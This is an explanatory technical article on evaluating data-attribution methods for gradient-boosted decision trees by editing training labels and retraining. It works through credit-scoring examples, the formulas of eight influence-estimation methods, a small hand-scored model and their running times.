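# Testing data-attribution methods by editing training labels

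## What an attribution score claims and how a label edit tests it

A data-attribution method gives each training example a score that estimates its effect on one of the model's predictions. People use data attribution, also called influence estimation, to explain surprising outputs and find bad training data. Different methods often produce different scores for the same model, so users need a way to check them. One way is to change the labels of the top-scoring examples, retrain the model, and measure how far the prediction moves.

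Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of past credit applicants, each labelled a good or a bad risk. The model classes a new applicant as a bad risk, and an attribution method identifies the 20 past records most responsible for that result. The bank's analysts set the labels on those 20 records to "good", leave the rest of each record unchanged, and retrain the model. If the method chose the right records, the new model should give the applicant a clearly better rating. If the rating changes no more than it does after relabelling 20 records drawn at random, the method did no better than chance.

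Data of this kind are public. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) compares eight attribution methods on 22 data sets, two of them about credit. One covers 1,000 German applicants with 20 attributes each, and the other covers 30,000 people in Taiwan with 23 attributes each. Editing twenty labels would affect 2 per cent of the German records and less than 0.1 per cent of the Taiwanese ones.

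### What the score measures

The training set $D$ is a collection of $n$ examples $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ holds the features (income, age, past loans) and $y_i$ is the label. A learning algorithm $A$ turns $D$ into a model $A(D)$. The test instance $z_e = (x_e, y_e)$ is the example outside the training set whose prediction we want to explain. In this case, it is the rejected applicant. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model's output fits the test instance's true label. It is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

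An attribution score is a number given to each training example for a particular test instance. The most direct way to compute it is leave-one-out (LOO), which retrains the model without the example and takes the loss on the test instance without the example minus the loss with it.

$$I_{\mathrm{LOO}}(z_i, z_e) = \ell\big(y_e,\, A(D \setminus \{z_i\})(x_e)\big) - \ell\big(y_e,\, A(D)(x_e)\big)$$

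Suppose the loss on the applicant is 0.30 with one old record in the training set and 0.34 without it. The record's score is +0.04. Because its presence lowers the loss, the record is called a proponent of the test instance. A record with a negative score raises the loss and is called an opponent. Brophy and colleagues took these terms from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

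The score's sign is relative to the applicant's true label, which may differ from the label the model predicted. If the applicant was a bad risk, the records behind the rejection are proponents, and relabelling them "good" should raise the loss. If the bank rejected a good risk by mistake, those records are opponents.

LOO requires one retraining per training example, so most methods estimate the effect with less computation, but they do not all estimate the same thing. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, calculate how the trained parameters would change if one example were given very slightly more weight, and extrapolate from that rate of change to full removal. TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, tracks the loss on the test instance during training and attributes to each example the changes that occur when the algorithm uses it.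 Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), treats TracIn separately because the methods it covers earlier all define influence by a change to the training set.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that a score has no meaning until one specifies the behaviour to measure, the intervention on the training example, and the training process that follows. They tested this on a logistic regression for clothing images, a model simple enough for them to compute the effects accurately. Changing any one of the three choices could change how the examples ranked. For instance, removing an example and giving it more weight produced different rankings, even though both calculations were exact. Changing a label is a different intervention from either, so a removal score does not directly measure its effect, and the label-edit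 test needs its own score.

### Why a ranking needs a test

Leave-one-out (LOO) retraining gives the correct effect of a single deletion by definition, at least when training involves no randomness, so researchers can use it to check scores that take less computation. Koh and Liang did this for a digit classifier. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects on one test image, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network, the correlation between them was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

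Users of attribution mostly want a set of examples, though, and no such yardstick exists for sets. There are about $3 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 examples from 1,000, and nobody can retrain for each. Adding up the individual scores does not solve this either, because the effect of removing one example depends on which others are removed. Brophy and colleagues found this problem in LOO itself. Its top-ranked example was the most influential one, but removing its top two examples raised the test loss less, on average, than removing the first alone.

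Researchers can sometimes test an attribution method by planting a known cause of error in the training data. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmission after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the data, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children had influence scores 30 to 40 times higher than the next most influential patients. This is good evidence that the method can find a cause concentrated in a few records, but it shows little about how well the method works on ordinary predictions, where influence may be spread across hundreds of records.

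If two attribution methods are designed to estimate the same quantity and disagree, at least one is wrong, but as Li and colleagues point out, the disagreement does not show which. Researchers therefore test a method's ranking by changing the top-ranked training examples, retraining the model, and checking whether its prediction moved as the ranking implied. Brophy and colleagues call what this tests fidelity, meaning how well a method predicts the model's actual behaviour after some operation on the training data.

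An attribution method's fidelity depends on the operation used to test it. Brophy and colleagues run several tests because the examples that matter most when deleted may not be the ones that matter most when relabelled. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report evidence for this in language models in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They found that deleting or reweighting the top-ranked examples had weak and erratic effects, while rewriting the responses in those examples strongly changed the model's behaviour.

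Retraining also adds noise. A neural network starts from random parameters and is trained on its data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues note in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that this makes it hard to tell which changes come from the data and which from chance. Fixing the random seed has limited benefit, partly because deleting even a few examples can shift when every later example appears in training. A label edit avoids this shift because it keeps the number of examples constant, but small differences can still grow over a long run. The usual remedy is to train several times and average the results.

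### Gradient-boosted decision trees

Much of the evidence on label edits comes from gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDTs), a standard choice for tabular data. A decision tree sends an example through a series of questions about its features, such as "is the income above 2,000?", until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, which holds a number. A GBDT starts from a constant, typically the average training label, and adds trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Its output for an example is the constant plus the numbers from the leaves the example reaches, one per tree. For a yes-or-no prediction, this total is in log-odds, which a standard formula converts into a probability.

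The label of a training example enters through the leaf values. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper behind one of the most widely used GBDT programs, derive the best value for a leaf once the tree's questions are fixed. With the learning rate included, leaf $l$ of tree $t$ has the value

$$\theta_{t,l} = -\,\eta\,\frac{\sum_{i} g_i}{\sum_{i} h_i + \lambda}$$

where the sums run over the training examples in that leaf. The gradient $g_i$ is the slope of example $i$'s loss with respect to its current prediction, and shows which way the prediction should move and how urgently. The second derivative $h_i$ measures how fast that slope changes. The constant $\lambda$ holds leaf values down, and the learning rate $\eta$ shrinks each tree's contribution so that later trees have something left to correct.

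In this example of a label edit, a good risk has label 1 and a bad risk has label 0. Under the usual logistic loss, $g_i$ is the predicted probability minus the label, and $h_i$ is the probability times one minus the probability. A leaf holds four past applicants, three bad risks and one good, all with a current probability of 0.5, and $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The gradients sum to 1 and so do the second derivatives, so the leaf value is −0.05, which lowers the log-odds of any new applicant who lands there by 0.05. Relabeling one of the bad risks as good makes the gradients cancel, so the leaf value becomes 0. Deleting that record instead would leave a value of about −0.03.

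In a real model the effect spreads beyond one leaf, because later trees start from the altered predictions and their leaf values change too. The splits may also change, since the algorithm picks each one by comparing the same sums of gradients on either side of it. Most attribution methods built for trees rely on the fixed-structure assumption, which is that a change in the training data alters only the leaf values and not the splits. Retraining chooses the splits again, so a test based on retraining exposes any error the assumption causes.

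### Where the test came from

The remove-and-retrain design comes from work on a related problem, finding which pixels in an image matter to a classifier. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) observed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that "there is no ground truth" for rankings of pixels by importance. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with a flat average colour in both the training and test images, then trains a new network on the altered training images. The more accuracy falls, the better the ranking. They trained five networks for every setting to account for chance variation, and found that many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

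ROAR's important addition was retraining. When Hooker and colleagues blanked out 90 per cent of the pixels at random, a network that had never seen such images fell to 0.5 per cent accuracy, while one trained on them reached 63.5 per cent, against 76.7 per cent on clean images. Most of the drop occurred because the damaged images were unfamiliar to the network, rather than because information was lost. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's results, but this fault concerns maps of pixels and has no obvious counterpart in a list of training records. The case for retraining is also simpler for training records, since an edited label can affect a model only through training.

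In *Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2016), Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu looked for training labels that, if changed, would correct a wrong prediction. They trained boosted trees on 500,000 flight records to predict delays and picked a test flight that the model got wrong. They then changed between 10 and 100 training labels, chosen by similarity to that flight, retrained the model and measured the improvement. Two similarity measures based on the examples' paths through the trees improved the prediction more than plain feature distance did, often several times more when few labels were changed. This is essentially a label-edit test, except that the edits are meant to correct the prediction.

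A year later, Koh and Liang worked out the theory for a training point that changes instead of disappearing. They moved a little weight from the original point to an altered copy and calculated how the trained parameters would respond. They noted that the same equations cover label changes, including jumps from one class to another, where no small step is possible. However, they did not test attacks on discrete data, and their retraining checks removed training points.

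Following ROAR, Brophy and colleagues tested attribution methods for GBDTs by removing the top-ranked training examples for one test instance, retraining, and recording the rise in loss. They also ran a "targeted" version that kept those examples in the training set but gave them all the same new label. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) instead scores removal by whether the prediction flips, and *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) looks for the fewest label changes that will flip it.

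### The test in four steps

For one test instance, the label-edit test runs as follows.

1. Compute an edit score for every training example. This is the estimated effect on the test instance of changing that example's label to the target label, written $y^*$.
2. Rank the examples from the most positive score to the most negative, so that the edits expected to raise the loss most come first.
3. Work down the list, giving each example the label $y^*$ and leaving its features alone, until the edit budget (the number or share of labels to change) runs out.
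4. Retrain on the edited data, and subtract the original loss on the test instance from the new one.

A larger rise in loss means a better ranking, provided the methods being compared used the same target label and budget. A single test instance may be unusual, so Brophy and colleagues repeated the procedure for 100 randomly chosen test instances in each data set.

A small rise in the loss is harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues had the same difficulty with removing pixels, where accuracy may hold up because the ranking missed the important pixels or because the remaining ones carry the same information. In the credit case, the method may have picked the wrong 20 records, or the rejection may depend on several hundred similar records, so that changing any 20 labels would have little effect. Running other methods on the same applicant helps to separate the two explanations. If editing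 another method's 20 records changes the loss substantially, the first method picked the wrong records. If no method's list does, an effective set of 20 may still exist, because the analysts have tried only the sets their methods picked.

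## How the methods under test score training examples

Brophy and colleagues compare eight attribution methods for gradient-boosted decision trees: LOO, SubSample, LeafRefit, LeafInfluence, LeafInfSP, BoostIn, TREX and TreeSim. Each gives every training example a removal score, which estimates how much deleting that example would raise the loss on a test instance. The label-edit test uses adapted versions of these scores.

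The methods differ mainly in how much of the training process they repeat. LOO and SubSample train whole new models. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence keep the splits of the existing trees and work out how the leaf values would change. LeafInfSP and BoostIn consider only the leaves that a training example shares with the test instance. TREX and TreeSim rely on how similarly the trees treat two examples. Depending on the method, the running time for one test instance on the same data ranges from less than a tenth of a second to almost ten hours.

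PyPI's *Influence Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* describes tree_influence, a Python library that implements BoostIn, TREX, LeafInfluence, TreeSim and LOO for models built with the main GBDT programs, including XGBoost and LightGBM.

### Retraining from scratch

LOO retrains the model in full, so it makes no assumptions about the trees. A data set of 30,000 records requires 30,000 retrainings, but the same retrained models can be used for any number of test instances.

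LOO can underrate examples that have duplicates. Pruthi and colleagues point out that deleting one of several copies or near copies from the training set is likely to have no effect, even when the copies together matter a great deal. If two past applicants have identical records, each can score close to zero because the other is still in the training set.

SubSample reduces this problem by measuring an example's effect in many smaller training sets. Brophy and colleagues train 4,000 models, each on a random 70 per cent of the data. The score is the average loss on the test instance among models trained without the example, minus the average among models trained with it:

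$$I_{\mathrm{Sub}}(z_i, z_e) = \frac{1}{|M_{-i}|}\sum_{m \in M_{-i}} \ell\big(y_e, f_m(x_e)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M_{+i}|}\sum_{m \in M_{+i}} \ell\big(y_e, f_m(x_e)\big)$$

Here $f_m$ is the $m$-th model, $M_{+i}$ is the group of models whose training data included example $i$, and $M_{-i}$ is the rest. A typical example appears in the training data of about 2,800 models and is missing from that of about 1,200. If the example has one duplicate, that duplicate is missing from roughly 30 per cent of the training sets, and the example's own effect is visible in the models trained on those sets.

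SubSample trains the same number of models whatever the size of the data, so it needs fewer trainings than LOO once there are more than 4,000 examples. However, its estimates are noisy. With groups of 2,800 and 1,200 models, chance gives the difference between the two average losses a standard error of about 3.5 per cent of the spread in loss from model to model, and one record among tens of thousands may well have a smaller effect than that. SubSample also estimates the effect of an example in a training set 30 per cent smaller than the full one, and each record tends to matter more in a smaller set.

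### Keeping the splits fixed

The remaining methods avoid retraining, and the four that calculate changes in leaf values do so under the fixed-structure assumption that no split changes.

Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018) introduced this approach in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* and gave two reasons for it. First, searching for the best splits is often the slowest part of building a tree, so skipping the search should save time. Second, standard calculus can handle leaf values, which shift gradually after a small change in the data, but not splits, which either stay the same or jump to a different feature or threshold.

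They also measured what happens when the assumption fails. Using the Adult data set, a collection of census records, they sorted training examples into those whose removal left the trees' structure intact and those whose removal changed it, and drew 2,000 from each group. They then compared LeafRefit's ranking of the examples with the ranking from actual leave-one-out retraining. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement near the top of the list, LeafRefit scored 1.00 for the first group, where the assumption held, and 0.10 for the second, where it failed. The comparison does not show how common such failures are, because they drew the same number of examples from each group.

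The differences between the methods are easier to see in a model small enough to work through by hand. *AXIL* (Geertsema and Lu, 2023) uses one with four training examples and two trees. The first tree puts examples 1 and 2 in one leaf and examples 3 and 4 in the other. The second tree puts examples 1 and 3 in one leaf and examples 2 and 4 in the other. The learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5, and there is no regularisation ($\lambda = 0$).

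Suppose record 1 is a good credit risk, with label 1, and the other three are bad risks, with label 0. The test instance is a new applicant who is a good risk and lands in the same leaves as record 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the loss is half the squared error. Each leaf value is then 0.5 times the average residual (the label minus the current output) in the leaf.

The model starts from the average label, 0.25. The residuals of records 1 and 2 are 0.75 and −0.25, which average 0.25, so their leaf value in the first tree is 0.125. The outputs for these two records rise to 0.375, while those for records 3 and 4 fall to 0.125. In the second tree, records 1 and 3 have residuals of 0.625 and −0.125, which average 0.25, so their leaf value is also 0.125. The new applicant's output is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.5, and the loss is 0.125.

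### LeafRefit and the cascade

LeafRefit deletes one training example and recalculates every leaf value in order, from the first tree to the last, with the splits unchanged:

$$I_{\mathrm{Refit}}(z_i, z_e) = \ell\big(y_e,\, \hat f_{-i}(x_e)\big) - \ell\big(y_e,\, f(x_e)\big)$$

where $f$ is the original model and $\hat f_{-i}$ has the same splits but leaf values refitted without example $i$. This matches the definition of LOO except that the trees keep their shape.

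The recalculation has to cover the whole model because each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. If record 2 is removed from the small model and the starting value stays at 0.25, record 1 has its leaf in the first tree to itself, and that leaf's value rises from 0.125 to 0.375. Record 1 then reaches the second tree with a residual of 0.375 instead of 0.625. This lowers the value of the leaf it shares with record 3 from 0.125 to 0.0625, even though record 2 was never in that leaf. The new applicant's output rises to 0.6875, compared with 0.75 if only the first tree were recalculated, and the loss falls from 0.125 to 0.049. Record 2's score is about −0.076, which makes it an opponent.

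In a model with a hundred trees, this cascade spreads much further. A changed leaf alters the model's output for every training example in it. Those examples fall into several leaves of the next tree and change those leaves' values, and within a few trees the outputs for most of the training set may be slightly different. LeafRefit has to recompute the gradients of all these examples at every tree, and repeat the process for each deleted example.

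The sources disagree about how the computation grows with the number of trees, $T$, and the number of training examples, $n$. Brophy and colleagues say that scoring one training example takes on the order of $Tn^2$ steps, while Sharchilev and colleagues give the same figure for scoring all $n$. The published algorithm supports Sharchilev and colleagues' lower estimate. For each deleted example, it makes one pass through the $T$ trees and updates $n$ outputs in each, which takes $Tn$ steps per example and $Tn^2$ for the full ranking. Even at this lower estimate, ranking 30,000 records with 100 trees takes 90 billion updates.

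### LeafInfluence

LeafInfluence replaces the deletion with a derivative. It builds on influence functions, the technique from classical statistics with which Koh and Liang extrapolate from a slightly reweighted example to a deleted one. Deletion changes the example's weight in the training loss by $-1/n$, and in the sign convention used here the estimated effect is

$$I_{\mathrm{IF}}(z_i, z_e) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(z_e)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_i)$$

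The vectors $\nabla\ell(z_e)$ and $\nabla\ell(z_i)$ show how the losses on the test instance and the training example change with each parameter. If the two point in similar directions, a step that reduces one loss also reduces the other, so the training example is a proponent. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters, and so how far those parameters will move in response to a given push. The formula requires the loss to curve upward in every direction at the trained parameters.

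A boosted-tree model does not fit this formula as it stands, because its splits have no gradient. Sharchilev and colleagues got round the problem by differentiating only the leaf values. For a small enough change in one example's weight, they argue, the splits really do stay the same, so the fixed-structure assumption holds automatically. Let $w_i$ be the weight of example $i$, normally 1. The derivative of the value $\theta_{t,l}$ of leaf $l$ in tree $t$ is

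$$\frac{\partial \theta_{t,l}}{\partial w_i} = -\,\frac{\overbrace{\mathbb{1}_{i \in l}\,\big(\eta\, g_i + h_i\,\theta_{t,l}\big)}^{\text{direct effect}} \;+\; \overbrace{\sum_{j \in l}\big(\eta\, h_j + k_j\,\theta_{t,l}\big)\,J_{ij}}^{\text{cascade}}}{\sum_{j \in l} h_j + \lambda}$$

As before, $g_j$ and $h_j$ are the first and second derivatives of training example $j$'s loss at its current output, and $k_j$ is the third. The factor $\mathbb{1}_{i\in l}$ is 1 if example $i$ is in the leaf and 0 otherwise, so example $i$ directly affects only the leaves that contain it. The quantity $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of example $j$'s output with respect to example $i$'s weight, accumulated over earlier trees. It starts at zero, and after each tree the algorithm adds the derivative of the value of the leaf that contains $j$.

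The score adds up these derivatives over the leaves $l_t(e)$ that the test instance reaches, and converts the total into a change in loss:

$$I_{\mathrm{LeafInf}}(z_i, z_e) = -\,g_e \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \theta_{t,\,l_t(e)}}{\partial w_i}$$

where $g_e$ is the slope of the test instance's loss at the model's final output.

LeafInfluence evaluates all its gradients on the original model, so it computes them once and reuses them for every training example, whereas LeafRefit needs new ones for each deletion. LeafInfluence still has to track $J_{ij}$ for every pair of examples, so the computation for a full ranking remains of order $Tn^2$.

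The derivative is exact only for very small changes, but deleting an example takes its weight from 1 to 0. In the small model, LeafInfluence gives record 1 a score of 0.094, while LeafRefit gives 0.314. The gap is large because the deletion removes one of only two records in the leaf, and it would be much narrower in a leaf with several hundred. In the Adult experiment, LeafInfluence scored 1.00 against the true derivative, whether or not removal changed the trees. This shows that the algorithm computes the derivative correctly, but not that it predicts what a retrained model will do.

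Geertsema and Lu show a fast way to follow the cascade. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence start from a training example and work forward through the trees, so they must trace each example's effects separately. AXIL starts from the test prediction and works backward from the last tree to the first, covering all the training examples in one pass. Its running time is of order $Tn$. For ten test predictions on a data set of 1,599 red wines, AXIL took 0.05 seconds and LeafInfluence took 64.9 seconds. However, AXIL measures how the prediction responds to changes in each training label rather than to deletion of the example, and it is exact only for models trained with squared-error loss. Brophy and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

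### LeafInfSP and BoostIn

The simplest way to cut the cost is to drop the cascade. Sharchilev and colleagues call this option "SinglePoint", and applying it to LeafInfluence gives LeafInfSP. It sets every $J_{ij}$ to zero, which leaves only the direct effect:

$$d_{t,i} = -\,\frac{\eta\, g_i + h_i\,\theta_{t,l}}{\sum_{j \in l} h_j + \lambda}, \qquad I_{\mathrm{SP}}(z_i, z_e) = -\,g_e \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\, d_{t,i}$$

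Here $l$ is the leaf that example $i$ reaches in tree $t$, and $s_t$ is 1 if the test instance reaches the same leaf and 0 otherwise. A training example that never shares a leaf with the test instance scores zero. The computation needed to rank all the examples falls to order $Tn$.

This shortcut treats the trees as independent, as in a random forest, where each tree is trained separately. In the Adult experiment, agreement between the LeafInfSP and full LeafInfluence rankings was 0.39 for examples whose removal left the trees intact, and 0.80 for the others. A compromise that updated only the eight leaves with the largest accumulated changes in each tree raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.94. So the cascade has a large effect on the ranking for many examples, and most of that effect comes from a small number of leaves.

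BoostIn arrives at nearly the same formula from TracIn, the method that Pruthi and colleagues designed for neural networks. In its idealised form, where the network trains on one example at a time, the scores of all the training examples add up to exactly the total fall in the test instance's loss during training. When the steps are small, a product of gradients approximates the change in loss at each one:

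$$I_{\mathrm{TracIn}}(z_i, z_e) = \sum_{t\,:\,z_i \text{ used at step } t} \eta_t\, \nabla\ell_t(z_e) \cdot \nabla\ell_t(z_i)$$

where the subscript on $\nabla\ell_t$ means that the gradients use the parameters as they stood at step $t$.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes that training on one example at a time would be too slow to be realistic. Networks learn from batches, so TracIn has to divide the credit for each step among the examples in the batch. In practice, it also relies on a few saved copies of the parameters, because replaying all of training would take too much computation.

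In BoostIn, a step is the addition of one tree. Every training example contributes to every tree, so the method must divide the credit for each step, and it does this using the direct effect $d_{t,i}$ on the leaf that the test instance reaches:

$$I_{\mathrm{BoostIn}}(z_i, z_e) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_e^{(t)}\, s_t\, d_{t,i}$$

$g_e^{(t)}$ is the slope of the test instance's loss just before training adds tree $t$ to the model. Computing it doesn't require saved copies of the model, because a finished GBDT still contains all its trees in order, and adding up their outputs one tree at a time recovers the model's output at every stage of training.

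BoostIn differs from LeafInfSP only in when it measures the slope of the test instance's loss. LeafInfSP multiplies the whole sum by the slope at the end of training, so each tree's direct effect has the same weight. BoostIn gives more weight to trees added while the loss was still steep. If the model learned to classify an applicant well early on, the records that shaped the first few trees dominate that applicant's BoostIn ranking.

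To be fast, both methods treat two examples as related in a tree only if they reach the same leaf. Two applicants who separate at the fifth question, because one earns slightly more than the threshold, therefore count as unrelated in that tree, just like two who separate at the first. *Enhancing Influence Estimation in Gradient Boosted Decision Trees Through Hierarchical Analysis* (Choubey, 2025) relaxes this rule with a variant called BoostInLCA, which also uses the part of the path that two examples share before they separate. In tests on 13 tabular data sets, BoostInLCA did better than BoostIn in three of five experiments and about equally well in the other two.

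### TREX and TreeSim

TREX trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original one, and then explains the surrogate. The surrogate represents each example only as a list of the leaves it reaches. It compares examples using a similarity function called a kernel. In the simplest version, the kernel $K(x, x')$ is the number of leaves two examples share across all the trees. Weighted versions can count a shared small leaf more than a shared large one.

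The surrogate gives each leaf a coefficient, and its output for an example is the sum of the coefficients of the leaves that the example reaches. Training chooses coefficients that reproduce the original model's predictions, with a penalty $\gamma$ on the sum of their squares. The penalty is what makes attribution possible. At the best coefficients, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the training examples, and rearranging that balance writes the surrogate's output $s$ as a sum with one term per training example:

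$$s(x_e) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, K(x_i, x_e), \qquad \alpha_i = -\,\frac{1}{2\gamma n}\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s(x_i)}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the surrogate's loss on example $i$. An example contributes heavily if it shares many leaves with the test instance and if the surrogate still has a large error on it, since only a strong pull from the example can hold the coefficients in place against the penalty. The example is a proponent if its term moves the output towards the test instance's true label, and an opponent if it moves the output away.

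The sum describes the surrogate exactly, but as Geertsema and Lu observe, the surrogate is not the GBDT, so the weights are only approximate for the model that users want to explain. TREX also ignores the order of the trees. Most of its computation goes into fitting the surrogate, which is done only once per model. After that, scoring the training examples for another test instance takes little more than looking up which leaves they share with it.

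TreeSim uses the similarity alone. It counts shared leaves and attaches a sign according to whether the labels agree:

$$I_{\mathrm{TreeSim}}(z_i, z_e) = \begin{cases} +K(x_i, x_e) & \text{if } y_i = y_e \\ -K(x_i, x_e) & \text{if } y_i \neq y_e \end{cases}$$

TreeSim uses no gradients, so it treats examples that were easy for the model the same as those that were hard. It also gives a late tree that barely changes the output as much weight as the first. TreeSim is therefore a useful baseline, because if a more elaborate method cannot beat it, the extra calculation has not improved the ranking.

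### The small model scored by hand

With squared-error loss and no regularisation, the direct effect of an example on its leaf is the learning rate times the gap between the example's residual and the leaf's average residual, divided by the number of examples in the leaf. The term $-g_e^{(t)}$ is the test instance's residual before tree $t$.

In the first tree, the new applicant shares a leaf with records 1 and 2, whose residuals, 0.75 and −0.25, average 0.25. Record 1's direct effect is 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.125, and record 2's is −0.125. The applicant's residual at this stage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the first tree adds 0.125 × 0.75 = 0.094 to record 1's BoostIn score and subtracts the same amount from record 2's.

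The applicant shares a leaf of the second tree with records 1 and 3, whose residuals are 0.625 and −0.125, with an average of 0.25. Their direct effects are 0.094 and −0.094. The applicant's residual has fallen to 0.625, so the second tree adds 0.059 to record 1's score and subtracts 0.059 from record 3's. Record 1's final total is 0.152.

TreeSim gives record 1 a score of +2 because it shares two leaves with the applicant and has the same label. Records 2 and 3 each share one leaf and have the opposite label, so both score −1. Record 4 shares no leaves and scores 0. The table also lists the scores from the other methods that work with fixed trees.

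| Record | Label | Leaf shared in | LeafRefit | LeafInfluence | LeafInfSP | BoostIn | TreeSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | both trees | +0.314 | +0.094 | +0.109 | +0.152 | +2 |
| 2 | bad | tree 1 | −0.076 | −0.047 | −0.063 | −0.094 | −1 |
| 3 | bad | tree 2 | −0.076 | −0.047 | −0.047 | −0.059 | −1 |
| 4 | bad | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five methods identify record 1 as the only proponent, but they differ on records 2 and 3. LeafInfSP and BoostIn score record 2 as the stronger opponent. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence, which account for the cascade, score the two equally because the second tree partly undoes record 2's larger direct effect, as the LeafRefit calculation showed. TreeSim also scores them equally, but only because it counts one shared leaf for each.

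### Running times

Brophy and colleagues timed the methods on their 22 data sets. Five of the methods took the following times for one test instance from Credit, the larger of the two credit data sets.

| Method | Seconds | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSim | 0.07 | instant |
| BoostIn | 0.21 | instant |
| TREX | 0.84 | one second |
| LOO | 3,250 | 54 minutes |
| LeafRefit | 35,359 | 9.8 hours |

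BoostIn was about 15,000 times faster than LOO. LeafRefit was meant to save retraining time, but it took almost 11 times as long as LOO. Sharchilev and colleagues had reported that their algorithms ran much faster than retraining. The results probably differ because GBDT programs have become extremely fast at choosing splits, while LeafRefit still has to update every training example at every tree in less optimised code. On data of this size, the fixed-structure assumption made the calculation both slower and less accurate.

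LeafInfluence is also hard to use on large data sets because it is slow. On regression data sets of up to about 1,600 examples, Geertsema and Lu found that it took 22 to 220 times as long as BoostIn to explain ten predictions, so they left it out for data sets with more than 2,000 examples. BoostIn and TREX took similar times on most of their data sets, usually well under a second, but on one with 8,192 examples TREX took 7.3 seconds and BoostIn took 1.0 second.

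## Turning a removal score into a label-edit score

A method could rank deletions perfectly and still pick the wrong labels to change, because a relabelled example still influences the model. Brophy and colleagues therefore convert most of the removal scores into edit scores before running the label-edit test.

### One edit as a removal and an addition

Write $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ for a training record and $z_i^* = (x_i, y^*)$ for the same record with the target label. Changing the label has the same result as deleting $z_i$ and adding $z_i^*$. Let $D^-$ be the training set without the record, $D^*$ the training set with the relabelled record in its place, and $L(\cdot)$ the loss on the test instance after training on a given set. The effect of the edit then splits into two parts:

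$$L(D^*) - L(D) \;=\; \underbrace{L(D^-) - L(D)}_{\text{removal score of } z_i} \;-\; \underbrace{\big[L(D^-) - L(D^*)\big]}_{\text{removal score of } z_i^*}$$

This equation is exact, but the removal score of $z_i^*$ belongs to a model trained on the edited data, and the whole purpose of an estimate is to avoid training that model. The approximation is to calculate both scores from the original model:

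$$I_{\mathrm{edit}}(z_i \to z_i^*, z_e) \;\approx\; I(z_i, z_e) - I(z_i^*, z_e)$$

Brophy (2022) gives this rule in a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, and applies it to LeafInfluence, LeafInfSP and BoostIn. These methods can score a record that was never in the training set because they use only the leaves the record reaches and the derivatives of its loss at the model's existing outputs. The relabelled record has the same features as the original, so it reaches the same leaves.

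If a record has a removal score of +0.04 and its relabelled version would have a score of −0.10, the edit score is 0.14, because the edit removes a helpful record and adds a harmful one. A record that already has the target label has an edit score of zero.

LOO and LeafRefit can measure the edit directly. LOO changes the label, retrains the model from scratch, and subtracts the old loss on the test instance from the new one. This requires another full round of retraining for each target label, because the models retrained without each record can't be used to score edits. LeafRefit also changes the label, but refits only the leaf values.

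SubSample, TREX and TreeSim most likely used their removal scores unchanged in the label-edit test. Brophy's thesis describes no conversion for them, and the code also suggests there was none. *TreeInfluence*, a reposted copy of the code by Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, lists 100 of its 259 files by name. LOO, LeafRefit, LeafInfluence, LeafInfSP and BoostIn each have a second file ending in "LE", which probably stands for "label edit". SubSample, TREX and TreeSim have only the ordinary file.

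This rule should make almost no difference for TreeSim. If the target label is the opposite of the test instance's label, the rule turns the similarity score $K$ of an example that agrees with the test instance into $K - (-K) = 2K$, and doubling every positive score leaves their order unchanged. SubSample and TREX are harder to convert. None of SubSample's 4,000 models was trained on the relabelled record, and TREX's surrogate has no weight for a record that was absent when it was fitted. Both methods may therefore be at a disadvantage in the test, regardless of how well they estimate removal.

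### Influence functions for a set of relabelled examples

For models with smooth parameters, such as logistic regression, the same idea gives a formula that covers many edits at once. Koh and Liang had moved a little weight from a training point to an altered copy of it. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) extended this to sets of points with changed features, changed labels or both, in order to remove leaked information from a trained model without retraining it. Labels matter here because each word in a language model's training text is both a label to predict and an input for predicting later words, so masking a leaked credit card number in the input alone would leave it in the labels.

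Warnecke and colleagues add $\epsilon$ times the loss on the corrected points to the training objective and subtract $\epsilon$ times the loss on the original points. At $\epsilon = 0$ the objective is the original one, and at $\epsilon = 1$ it is the objective for the fully corrected data. An influence function takes the slope at $\epsilon = 0$ and extrapolates to $\epsilon = 1$.

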